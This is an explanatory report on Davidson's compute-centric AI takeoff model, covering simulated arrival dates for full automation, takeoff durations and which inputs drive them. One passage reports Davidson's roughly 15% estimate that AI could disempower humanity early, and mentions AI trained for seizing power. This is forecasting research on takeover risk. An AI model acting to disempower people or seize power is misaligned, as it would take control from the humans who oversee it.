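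The growth rates in Bio Anchors also imply a takeoff duration, although Cotra did not set out to forecast one. *Takeoff speeds report* adds these rates together and finds that effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year while spending is rising quickly and by 0.26 afterwards. A gap of 4 OOMs would therefore take 11 years to cross at the faster rate and 15 at the slower. The FTM's takeoff of 12 years without automation is within that range. Davidson's more detailed treatment of investment therefore changes the duration little by itself, and nearly all of the reduction to 5 years comes from including automation by AI.

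Davidson points out that the table also understates the difference in dates, because Bio Anchors forecasts a slightly different event, the arrival of AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. That is an easier target than automating every cognitive task.

### Takeoff with AI's contribution switched off

Automation shortens the best-guess takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson notes in a footnote that a very simple model gives very similar results. That model treats the effective FLOP gap as a distance of one unit, which the world crosses at a constant speed of one unit per second without help from AI.

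The multipliers for partial automation show why the answer is near 2.5. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do, x, rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the distance. If speed rises by the smallest multiplier, 1/(1 − x), the crossing takes half as long as it would without automation, because the integral of (1 − x) is 1/2. If it rises by the largest, 1/(1 − x)³, the crossing takes a quarter as long, because the integral of (1 − x)³ is 1/4. Automation therefore makes the crossing two to four times as fast, and the simulated figure is towards the lower end of that range. This simple model leaves out equipment, factories and diminishing returns, all of which weaken the effect of automation.

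A longer list of takeoff durations covers five cases. These figures are unconfirmed and do not appear in Davidson's summary, so they are better treated as indications than as published results.

| Case | Years with automation | Years without automation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive inputs | 0.4 | 0.9 | about 2 |
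| Medium, conservative inputs | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

The medium case is the best-guess run, and its 5.0 years matches the summary. The short and long cases presumably correspond to the low and high training requirements in the comparison with Bio Anchors. An aggressive input is set to the end of its range that makes takeoff faster, and a conservative input is set to the end that makes it slower.

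Two discrepancies call for caution with these numbers. The medium case without automation takes 14 years, but the summary gives about 12. The short case without automation also takes longer than the medium one, although a narrower gap should by itself make the crossing quicker. If "short" means an AGI requirement of 1e33 and a gap of 3 OOMs, something else must be slowing that run, and the figures do not show what.

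If the last two rows are roughly right, the choice of inputs matters more than whether AI helps with its own development. Switching automation off changes the duration in the medium case by a factor of about 3. Moving the inputs from one end of their ranges to the other changes the duration by a factor of almost 70, from five months to 27 years.

The input ranges for such runs are wide. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he would be surprised if world spending on chips grew by less than 10% or more than 40% a year after wake-up. He can imagine the share of chips used in the largest training run rising tenfold in six months or in four years. For the returns to software R&D, the random simulations use values from 0.8 to 5. At the low end, software progress could not sustain itself even if AI did all the research, while at the high end one doubling of cumulative research would make algorithms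 32 times as efficient.

The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, though this is more likely than if they were independent. Davidson expects investment to move together across areas, so a world that spends heavily on chip research would also spend heavily on software. He has no similar reason to expect high returns to research to come with rapid factory building, for example. The aggressive and conservative runs show the extremes of what the model can produce and are not forecasts.

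"Aggressive" also refers only to the duration. Some settings that shorten takeoff make AGI arrive later, most clearly a narrow gap. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP and the gap is only 1 OOM, AI cannot do 20% of tasks until a training run reaches 1e35 FLOP, so it gives researchers little help before then. AI then goes from 20% to 100% of tasks very quickly, but it starts late.

### What one run can show

A single run helps a reader trace causes because it has one wake-up date, one path for chip prices and one path for algorithms, all consistent with each other. The reader can see which of them is changing at any point and how each affects the rest. Changing one input and rerunning the model isolates that input's effect, and Davidson found this way that automation shortens the best-guess takeoff by about 7 years. Epoch AI's site has a "timelines analysis" that makes such comparisons, with several scenarios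 side by side.

A run can also give a date for any event that the model represents. Davidson's examples include the year in which AI could readily add $10 trillion to world output, automate 30% of research, or produce as much cognitive work as 10 billion people. The model has no variable for the events that worry safety researchers most directly, such as AI becoming better than people at deception, so a run cannot date them. A reader would have to guess what share of tasks AI could do when such an event happened, then look up the year in which the run reaches that share.

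The best-guess run gives no probability, and 2044 is not necessarily the most likely year. Central inputs may not produce a central output. The median takeoff across the random simulations is about three years, compared with five in the best-guess run, partly because the simulations draw smaller gaps on average than the central 4 OOMs. The run is also smoother than the world is likely to be, because capabilities rise along a fixed curve with no sudden jumps.

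The medians are easy to mistake for a single run. In a video script for the animation channel Rational Animations, Liu and Writer correctly explain that each simulation yields "one possible scenario for the future", but then combine the two medians, 2043 and three years, into a scenario in which AI could automate 20% of human labour by 2040 and all of it by 2043. That pair of dates may not have come from any simulation. Davidson's best-guess run, which is a single scenario, starts takeoff at about the same time, in 2039, but takes two years longer to finish it.

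## The spread of dates and durations across 10,000 runs

Epoch AI's 10,000 random simulations reflect Davidson's uncertainty about his inputs, which the best-guess run leaves out. Epoch AI ranked the results, so the 10th-percentile arrival date, for example, is the date by which a tenth of the simulations have reached full automation.

### How a simulation gets its inputs

Davidson gave nearly every input a conservative, a central and an aggressive value. The computer draws a number between the conservative and central values half the time, and between the central and aggressive values the other half. Within each range it uses a log-uniform distribution, which makes intervals spanning the same ratio equally likely. For example, a number between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4.

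The returns to software R&D, for example, range from 0.8 to 5 around a central value of 1.25. Under this rule, a quarter of the draws fall in each of the ranges 0.8 to 1, 1 to 1.25, 1.25 to 2.5, and 2.5 to 5. The central value is the median, but the high draws are much further from it than the low ones. Three quarters of the draws are above 1, the level at which software progress could sustain itself if AI did all the research. Self-sustaining progress would be less common than this suggests, because returns fall during a simulation as algorithms improve.

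The exception is the AGI training requirement, whose distribution Davidson took from Bio Anchors and shifted up tenfold to fit AGI. According to a footnote in the copy at Open Philanthropy, he also cut the probability that AGI would need more computation than evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

The inputs are also correlated. The strongest correlation is between different kinds of AI investment, and high training requirements tend to come with wide gaps. Low requirements tend to come with fast investment growth, because spending would start from a smaller base. These correlations make extreme results more common, since several inputs can push the result in the same direction. Davidson thinks he probably set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate the extremes. But the model would also understate them to some degree, because no input with a range can fall outside that range.

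### Discarding draws that contradict the AI of the time

Some combinations of inputs imply that AI was far more useful when Davidson wrote than it actually was. The simulation redraws the inputs whenever they imply that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy's tasks, or more than 5% of the tasks in AI research and chip design.

If a simulation draws an AGI training requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, the curve relating compute to tasks starts one and a half gaps below that requirement, at 1e24 FLOP. Developers had already used 3e24 FLOP by 2022, so AI should have been doing a noticeable share of the world's work by then. It was not, so the draw has to be discarded.

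The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling on the gap for any training requirement:

| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Widest gap that puts the start of the curve above 3e24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1e28 | about 2.3 OOMs |
| 1e30 | about 3.7 OOMs |
| 1e32 | 5 OOMs |
| 1e36 | about 7.7 OOMs |

These ceilings ignore improvements in algorithms since 2020 and the separate rule for research tasks, both of which make the real limits tighter.

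The simulation never redraws the training requirement. Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements because AI seemed far from transforming the economy, so redrawing would count the same evidence twice. When a run combines a small requirement with a wide gap, it therefore usually has to draw a narrower gap. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) to 3.3 (a factor of about 2,000).

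### When full automation arrives

Davidson's report gives the arrival dates, and *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the playground's website, adds the dates of two earlier events. Dates are in decimal years, so 2043.3 is about April 2043.

| Percentile | Wake-up | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2024.0 | 2024.8 | 2025.7 |
| 10% | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 |
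| 20% | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 |
| 50% | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 |
| 80% | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 |
| 90% | 2083.1 | 2088.2 | 2100 or later |

Each column is ranked separately, so the dates in a row need not come from the same simulation.

The distribution is much wider on the late side. The 20th percentile for full automation is about 11 years before the median, while the 80th is 27 years after it. This is probably because training compute can grow slowly for a long time before wake-up. Developers can scale up quickly in the 2020s by using a larger share of the world's chips, so a somewhat higher training requirement delays them only a little. Once they can't increase that share much further, each additional factor of ten in training compute takes much longer, unless AI is already good enough to attract more investment and help with research.

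Full automation arrives before 2100 in 89% of the simulations. The 4% chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution used can explain only part of the remaining 11%. The other runs presumably combine a high training requirement with poor returns to research, slow investment or a narrow gap.

The median date for the 20% mark is 2038.3, whereas subtracting the median duration from 2043 gives roughly 2040. The minority of very long takeoffs probably accounts for much of the difference.

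The median date for training the first AGI is 2043.2, about a month before the median date for full automation, when the world could run enough copies to replace everyone. At the 10th percentile the gap is half a year, which fits Davidson's expectation that chips are more likely to run short when AGI needs little compute to train. At the 80th percentile, full automation comes slightly before AGI (2070.3 against 2070.6), probably because the model lets weaker AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, which counts towards automation but not towards AGI.

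### How long takeoff lasts

All the durations below leave out the simulations in which full automation fails to arrive by 2100.

| Years from 20% to 100%, by percentile | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 28 |
| Tasks in AI research and chip design | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 30.7 |

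The 90th percentile of takeoff duration for the whole economy is more than 15 times the 10th. Long takeoffs raise the mean to 5.1 years, well above the median. Leaving out the 11% of simulations without full automation shortens the durations a little. If all of those simulations had takeoffs longer than the median, including them would raise the median to about 3.5 years.

Davidson says most takeoffs of under a year happen because the gap is small and the largest training run still uses so few of the world's chips that a developer can cross most of the gap by buying or renting more. Short takeoffs are also more likely if AI has already taken over much of AI research by the time takeoff starts.

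Takeoff lasts more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to develop. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says he found it difficult to produce such a long takeoff with the model unless the training requirement was at least 1e38 FLOP. Progress is already fast, and investment and automation will probably speed it up after 20% automation. If full automation still takes more than ten years from that point, it must be far harder than 20% automation, which is already far beyond the AI of 2023. Anyone who expects a takeoff lasting decades must therefore expect either an enormous training requirement or an AI industry that barely responds to systems worth trillions of dollars a year.

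The same simulations give similar takeoff durations with other start and end points. World output growth takes a median of 2.4 years to rise from 5% a year to 20%. *Takeoff speeds report* uses 5% because it is clearly above the recent 3%, and 20% because people would probably struggle to keep up with an economy growing that fast. AI takes a median of 2.1 years to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it tenfold.

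### Why the median is three years when the best-guess run takes five

The best-guess run uses a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, but the gap is smaller in the typical simulation because of the redraws. Davidson estimates that this alone shortens the typical takeoff from about five years to about four.

The rest of the difference comes from how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. In the best-guess run it is slightly easier, while in many of the simulations it is much easier. In those simulations, AI can do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, so progress is very fast from the start of takeoff. This brings the median takeoff duration down to about three years.

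The durations for research tasks support this explanation. Measuring takeoff by research tasks removes the head start, because the measurement then begins when AI can do only a fifth of research. In the best-guess run, *Takeoff speeds report* gives 5.5 years for research tasks and 5.0 years for the whole economy. In the random simulations, the medians are 4.3 and 2.9 years, so the head start matters more there.

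The three-year figure is the better forecast if the ranges are reasonable, because it allows for errors in Davidson's central values. But the ranges are mostly guesses.

### The rerun with a lower training requirement

Davidson acknowledges that his median training requirement of 1e36 FLOP is higher than some other people's. Epoch AI therefore reran the whole analysis with a median of about 1e31, a hundred thousand times lower, and kept the ranges for all other inputs the same. This version appears on the site as the "aggressive" analysis, and some people have since cited its dates rather than the main ones.

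| Percentile | Arrival date | Duration, whole economy (years) | Duration, research tasks (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2024.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2027.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2028.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2033.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 2044.1 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 2054.9 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 20 | 24.2 |

The median arrival date moves almost ten years earlier, and the median takeoff shortens from 2.9 years to 1.7. The late dates move the most, with the 80th percentile going from 2070 to 2044, because far fewer simulations spend a long time in the slow years before wake-up.

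Research takeoffs change much less. Their median duration falls from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the fastest fifth are no faster than before. One possible reason is that AGI arrives when the world has fewer chips, so there are fewer AI researchers to speed up the last steps.

### Why easier AGI comes both earlier and faster

A low training requirement brings the arrival date forward. It also shortens takeoff, because the gap has to fit between existing AI and AGI. If AGI needs only 3 OOMs more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap must be less than 3 OOMs.

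The world also crosses the gap faster if AI reaches the 20% mark soon, because the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips and developers can raise that share quickly. If AI reaches the mark decades later, that share has probably been at its cap for years, and growth has to come from better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets. The sampling strengthens this effect because simulations with low requirements also tend to draw faster growth in investment.

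Short takeoffs mostly occur in the simulations where AGI comes early, even though Davidson also concludes that a faster takeoff means later AGI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he finds that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three if the training requirement is held fixed. But the training requirement varies enormously between simulations, and this variation outweighs the delay. The simulations where AI moves fastest therefore tend to leave the least time to prepare.

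### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson does not simply adopt the simulated distribution. He adjusted it by eye for things the model leaves out, and his June 2023 beliefs about the duration are:

| Years from 20% to 100%, by percentile | 3% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Research tasks | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

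Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that crosses even a wide gap, and the model does not allow such jumps. He puts the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%, counting a jump as substantial if it equals more than ten years of earlier progress.

Davidson also made takeoffs in general about 30% longer, because laboratories would need time to start using AI in their own research, people would need time to move to new tasks, and developers would have to gather data and do other laborious work that the model leaves out. He did not allow for a deliberate slowdown, such as governments or companies delaying deployment by more than six months because of catastrophic risks.

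Moving 10% of the probability to very short takeoffs and stretching the rest by 30% nearly cancel at the median, which comes out at a little over three years. The same adjustments give a 90th percentile of about 15 years, but Davidson's is 20, so he must also have widened the upper tail by judgement.

His January 2023 post gives nearly the same beliefs in a different form, with about 10% on a takeoff of under three months, 25% on under a year, 50% on under three years and 80% on under ten. If his median training requirement were 1e31, he would put 40% on under a year, 70% on under three and 90% on under ten. He says his probabilities are still changing and that further arguments could easily shift them. The three-month figure seemed especially fragile to him.

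Davidson also estimates a probability of about 15% that AI could disempower humanity before it adds even $3 trillion a year to the economy. This could happen if takeoff is fast, businesses are slow to adopt AI, or laboratories keep their best systems for their own research. He does not go higher because $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could take over. He also expects companies to try hard to make money from AI and to train it more for paid work than for seizing power.

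The durations above exclude the step from AGI to superintelligence. The simulations give no distribution for that step, which Davidson expects to take less than a year.

### The chance that output doubles in four years before it doubles in one

Whether a takeoff counts as "slow" depends on the definition. Bostrom's categories refer to the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises them as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Davidson's estimate of under a year for this step would usually be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

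Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that depends on world output instead of a fixed number of years. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If output rises from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 in the fifth, takeoff is slow, and people have had four years of growth several times faster than today's before the most extreme growth begins. If output instead rises from 100 to 150 over those four years and then to 300 in the fifth, takeoff is fast.

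*Monte Carlo analysis* puts the probability of a slow takeoff at 74%. The figure is reportedly 49% for the rerun with the lower training requirement. This second figure is less certain because it appears in neither Davidson's summary nor Epoch AI's introduction to the site, though a large drop would be expected given the rerun's shorter takeoffs.

A 74% chance of a slow takeoff may look odd beside a median duration of three years. The two are compatible because the four-year period can begin before AI reaches the 20% mark, when automation and investment are already raising growth. The median doubling times in the years before full automation show how this happens:

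| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Each figure is a separate median, so it's possible that no single simulation follows this path. Ten years before the end of the path, output doubles about as slowly as it does now. Five years before the end, the growth rate has more than doubled, and by the last year output doubles in about eight months.

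The growth rates for output are probably too high, as in the best-guess run, and it is not obvious which way this biases the 74%. The model ignores slow adoption, which would make growth more gradual in most industries and so favour a slow takeoff. But if regulation and caution hold AI back until it is superhuman and then ease, most of the growth could come at once.

Christiano's test generalises to the ratio between one doubling time and the next. A four-year doubling followed directly by a one-year doubling has a ratio of 4. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was ratios of about 2. *Takeoff speeds report* classes ratios of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. Davidson guesses there that a couple of the ratios will be 3 or 4 and later ones slightly under 2. He gives a probability of more than 20% to at least one ratio above 8, but also thinks it plausible that every ratio will be under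 2.

He compared these guesses with economic history, using his colleague David Roodman's estimates of past world output. Each of the four doublings of output between 1100 and 1913 took between about a third and a half as long as the one before. Each of the five doublings since then took more than half as long as the one before, and the one that ended in 2000 took longer than its predecessor. The only doubling that plausibly took less than a quarter as long as the one before came around the agricultural revolution. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be a sharper acceleration than the Industrial Revolution, and about a quarter of the main simulations contain one.

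### Which medians to quote

Davidson's report and *Monte Carlo analysis* both give a median arrival date of 2043.3 and a median takeoff duration of 2.9 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website as the playground, gives 2045 and 3.6 years.

Chance cannot explain the difference. With 10,000 simulations, repeating the analysis with the same settings would rarely move the median duration by more than about 0.1 years, or the median date by more than about a year. The selection of simulations also can't explain it, since both durations assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The inputs, their ranges or the code must have changed between the two runs.

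The 2045 figures are probably left over from an earlier run. The detailed results on the site match the published report, and Davidson did revise at least one input, raising wake-up from 3% of tasks to 6%. But the description page has no date or explanation, so this is an inference.

The figures to quote are those in Davidson's report, an arrival date of 2043 and a takeoff duration of 2.9 years (or "about three"). The duration assumes arrival before 2100. One passage in his summary mistakenly gives the 90th percentile of the duration as 11 years. The full results give 12.5 years, which is the number to use.

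## Which inputs move the dates and durations most

The random simulations change every input at once, so they show how uncertain the forecasts are but not which guesses cause the uncertainty. To find the guesses that matter most, Davidson also changed one input at a time. He moved each from its conservative value to its aggressive one, held the others fixed and compared the results. These are the seven inputs that he found most important for the takeoff duration, in order:

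| Rank | Input | Central value | Change that shortens takeoff | Effect of that change on the arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | Lower requirement | Earlier |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | Narrower gap | Later |
| 3 | Penalty for parallel research | Twice the research effort gives about 1.6 times the progress | Smaller penalty | Probably a little earlier |
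| 4 | Returns to software R&D | 1.25 | Higher returns | Earlier |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Slightly easier | Much easier | Earlier |
| 6 | How far unautomated tasks hold research back (ρ) | −0.5 | Weaker bottleneck (ρ nearer zero) | Earlier |
| 7 | How far running time can replace training compute | Training run 1 to 3 OOMs smaller | More replacement | Earlier |

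Davidson's summary ranks the inputs but doesn't give the size of each effect. The numbers of years below come from elsewhere in his work or from arithmetic on his figures. The last column is also partly inferred, because he discusses dates for only some of these inputs.

### What changing one input at a time misses

Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis". One limitation is that an input's rank depends on how wide a range Davidson gave it. The returns to software R&D range from 0.8 to 5. If he had been more certain of them and chosen a narrower range, they would have ranked lower, even though the model would respond to them in the same way.

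The test also misses interactions, where the value of one input changes how much another matters. Suppose human effort in software research grows at 25% a year and effective compute at 100%. While people do all the research, doubling the returns to that research from 1.25 to 2.5 raises software growth from 31% a year to 62%. Once AI does 80% of the research, total research input grows at 85% a year, and the same doubling eventually raises software growth from 106% to 212%. So the gain from higher returns is more than three times as large when AI does most of the research. A test that holds the other inputs at their central values measures the effect of higher returns for only one path of automation.

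Some combinations also contradict what AI could do when Davidson wrote. An 8-OOM gap with a training requirement of 1e36 FLOP puts the start of the task curve at 1e24 FLOP, less than developers had used by 2022. The random simulations would reject that combination.

### The training requirement

In Davidson's scenarios, the AGI training requirement ranges from 1e33 to 1e39 FLOP. Epoch AI's rerun with a lower median gave earlier arrival dates and shorter takeoffs, partly because a low requirement leaves less room for the gap. Even with the same gap, the requirement would matter because it determines when takeoff starts. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the dividing line at about 2e29 effective FLOP, which a $1 billion training run would provide in 2030 on the Bio Anchors trends. If AI reaches the 20% mark with less, takeoff starts before 2030, and developers can still multiply the largest run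 by 10 to 1,000 just by using more of the world's chips. If it takes more, Davidson expects room for a factor of only 10 to 100.

The FTM also lowers the returns to chip and software research by a constant amount for each OOM of progress, until they reach zero at physical limits. For example, if the limit is 6 OOMs away and the returns start at 2, they fall to 1 after 3 OOMs. The harder AGI is to train, the more of the takeoff happens after returns have fallen. For chips, though, Davidson found that this decline makes no significant difference if the limit is at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar.

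### Why a wider gap makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier

*Takeoff speeds report* ranks the effective FLOP gap second, after the training requirement, among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. Davidson thinks the gap could be anything from 1 to 8 OOMs. It is also the input most likely to confuse playground users, because changing it moves the two main outputs in opposite directions.

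Suppose the training requirement for AI that can do 100% of tasks stays at 1e36 FLOP, but the gap between it and the 20% requirement widens. AI then needs less compute to do any share of tasks below 100%, so useful AI arrives earlier. Companies start spending more sooner, and AI starts helping with research on chips and algorithms sooner. The largest training run therefore starts growing quickly sooner and reaches 1e36 FLOP at an earlier date. But takeoff, the time from 20% to 100%, takes longer because the largest run has more OOMs to cover after passing the 20% requirement. A narrower gap has the reverse effect.

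Davidson's rule of thumb, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that a takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years. Takeoff runs from AI that can do 20% of tasks to full automation, so its start comes about five years later (two plus three). Each year cut from takeoff therefore delays AI that can do 20% of tasks by about two and a half years.

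The rule makes it possible to estimate what happens with other gaps. Without help from AI, Davidson's simple calculation gives takeoffs of about 3 years for a gap of 2 OOMs, 8 years for 4 and 12.5 years for 6. If automation shortens all three by the same proportion, so that the middle one matches the 5 years of the best-guess run, the others last about 2 and 8 years. Applying the two-for-three rule to the differences gives these dates for a training requirement of 1e36:

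| Effective FLOP gap | Effective FLOP at wake-up | Effective FLOP at the 20% mark | AI reaches the 20% mark | Takeoff duration | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | about 2e33 | 1e34 | 2046–47 | about 2 years | 2048–49 |
| 4 OOMs | about 5e30 | 1e32 | 2039 | about 5 years | 2044 |
| 6 OOMs | about 1e28 | 1e30 | 2031–32 | about 8 years | 2039–40 |

Only the middle row describes a run that Davidson reports. The other rows are rough, but the 6-OOM row agrees with his other figures. The largest run in 2030 would use around 2e29 effective FLOP. After wake-up, the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, so it would pass 1e30 in 2031.

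The dates in the 2-OOM row may be too early. In that case, investors do not wake up until a training run reaches about 2e33, more than 400 times the wake-up level in the best-guess run. If the largest run grew until then at only 0.26 OOMs a year, the slower of the two rates implied by Bio Anchors, wake-up would come in about 2047 and full automation in about 2050.

The same rule helps separate the effects of the requirement and the gap in Davidson's three scenarios, where full automation arrives in 2038, 2044 and 2050. He paired an easy requirement of 1e33 with a 3-OOM gap and a hard one of 1e39 with a 6-OOM gap. If the rule holds for those requirements too, keeping the gap at 4 OOMs would move the easy case to about 2036 and the hard case to about 2055. The requirement alone would then change the date by nearly 20 years, compared with 12 when the gap changes too.

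Neither a narrow nor a wide gap is clearly better for people trying to prepare. With a narrow gap, full automation arrives later, but AI can do a large share of the world's work for only about the last two years before it. A wide gap extends that period to about eight years, but it starts much sooner.

### The penalty for parallel research

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress made in a year, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The FTM represents it by raising each year's research input to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, where 1 means no penalty. Davidson's best guess for λ is about two thirds, so doubling the research input gives about 1.6 times the progress.

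The parallelization penalty has no effect on the forecast while research spending grows at a steady rate. Past data show only how much progress came from a given growth in spending, which depends on the returns multiplied by λ. Assuming a larger penalty therefore requires higher returns to fit the same history, and the two changes cancel.

The penalty for doing research in parallel (λ) and the higher estimate of research returns that comes with it cancel out while research grows steadily, but not when it speeds up, as it does in a takeoff. Suppose spending on chip research has grown at 5% a year for a long time and then jumps to 17% growth. Eight years later, FLOP per dollar would be growing at about 55% a year with no penalty and about 45% with a λ of two thirds. Both rates would be on their way to 88%, but with the penalty every stage of the acceleration would take one and a half times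 as long. The effect is larger when AI takes over much of the work. If AI multiplied research input by eight within a few months, progress would at first be eight times as fast without the penalty and four times as fast with it.

The effect on the arrival date is smaller and less certain because the penalty's lag also applies when growth slows. Growth in chip research spending had already slowed, and the penalty makes chip progress respond to that slowdown more gradually. Chips therefore improve slightly faster before wake-up than they would without the penalty, which offsets part of the delay after wake-up.

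The penalty also affects how useful fast-thinking AI is. If λ is two thirds, a thousand people working for a year achieve about 100 times as much as one person. One researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast duplicates no work and achieves a thousand times as much, or ten times more than the thousand people. *Takeoff speeds report* uses this calculation to support the tenfold advantage that Davidson gives AI researchers for speed. If λ were 0.8, the advantage would be only about fourfold. But the FTM treats the advantage as a separate input, so changing λ alone leaves this effect out and may overstate how much a smaller penalty would speed up takeoff.

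### The returns to software R&D

Davidson's central value for the returns to software research is 1.25. After wake-up, with research inputs growing 25% a year, this makes software double every 2.2 years. Doubling takes about 3.5 years at the low end of his range, 0.8, and less than seven months at the high end, 5. He got 1.25 by halving a measured value of 2.5. Using 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and also shorten takeoff.

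Progress in software can sustain itself only if the returns are above 1, but it would be very fast for a while even with poor returns, because AI would do so much more research than people had. At returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the fastest doubling took a week, the next four would take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, so software would become 16 times as efficient in 30 weeks. This may partly explain why the returns rank only fourth.

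*Takeoff speeds report* shows how Davidson reached his 65% chance of self-sustaining acceleration. He started at about 50%, based on how quickly image-recognition systems became more efficient. Those data count only ways of getting the same performance with less computing power, so he raised the figure to 85% to allow for algorithms that make AI more capable. He then lowered it to 70%, because researchers need computing power for experiments and a fixed stock of chips might not provide enough.

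The final reduction, to 65%, came from a suspicion that much progress in algorithms consists of learning to use bigger computers. Christiano and Shulman commissioned a test of this with two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. At a low level of computing power, Stockfish needed 100 times less computation to match Fritz. At a level 100 times higher, it needed about 500 times less, which suggests that newer algorithms benefit from larger computers. But Stockfish's lead in chess rating points was bigger at the low level, about 1,000 compared with 800 at the high level. Davidson found the result ambiguous and made only a small adjustment.

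Davidson estimated the returns for this period at about 3, then reduced the figure to 2 because of the need for experiments. Both figures are higher than the FTM's 1.25. They are not directly comparable with it because they include gains in what AI can do as well as in efficiency, but they suggest that the FTM's central value is conservative. Davidson expects the acceleration, if it happens, to continue for 2 to 3 OOMs of software progress before the returns fall too far.

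### How much of the research AI can take over

The fifth input is how much less training compute AI needs to automate research on chips and algorithms than to automate other work. If research takes ten times less, AI trained with 1e32 effective FLOP can do the share of research tasks that would otherwise take 1e33. On the best-guess curve, that AI can do about 37% of research tasks but only 20% of tasks in the economy. If research takes 100 times less, it can do about 56% of research tasks.

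In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses what this does to the speed of progress at the start of takeoff:

| Share of AI research tasks automated | Speed of research progress | Davidson's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (conservative) | about 1.3 times as fast | 15% chance of a smaller effect |
| 40% (somewhat aggressive) | about 1.8 times as fast | 30% chance of a larger effect |

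The model's formula allows 1.25 to almost 2 times as much research when AI does 20% of the tasks, and 1.7 to 4.6 times as much when it does 40%. Davidson's guesses are near the bottom of both ranges, as if AI would do little more than free researchers to work on other tasks.

The bottleneck setting ρ, the sixth input, partly determines where a run falls within those ranges. When ρ is −0.5 and AI does half of the research tasks, unlimited copies of it can multiply research by at most 8. The limit would be 4 if ρ were −1 and 32 if it were −0.25.

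These limits differ widely, but the resulting takeoff durations differ less. If the share of automated tasks rises evenly across the gap, the crossing is two to six times as fast as it would be without automation when ρ is −0.25, two to four times as fast when ρ is −0.5, and two to three times as fast when ρ is −1. The choice of ρ matters most when AI has taken over a large share of the work and can run far more copies than it needs. It matters less when little is automated, because a bottleneck has little AI work to hold back, and when everything is automated, because no human tasks are left to cause a bottleneck.

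### Running time in place of training compute

The seventh input is a cap on how much training compute an AI can replace by working on a problem for longer, for example by making many attempts at it. This is worthwhile because training an AI takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it. Suppose a developer trains AGI on 1e36 effective FLOP over four months, or about 1e7 seconds, which requires computers that perform 1e29 effective FLOP per second. If one copy of AGI needs 1e16 effective FLOP per second to work at a human pace, the same computers can run 10 trillion copies as soon as training ends. (*Takeoff speeds report* uses 1e17 for the hardest tasks, which would allow 1 trillion copies.) That is more workers than the world could use at once, so most of the computing power could go towards making a weaker AI perform better.

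In Davidson's example, a developer stops at a training run of 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires. Its computers could run 100 billion copies of AGI if it had one. Suppose the weaker AI can match AGI by using 100 times as much computation on each problem. The same computers could then do the work of 1 billion AGIs. Davidson guesses that each AGI would produce six times as much as a person in ordinary work, so their total output would equal that of 6 billion people.

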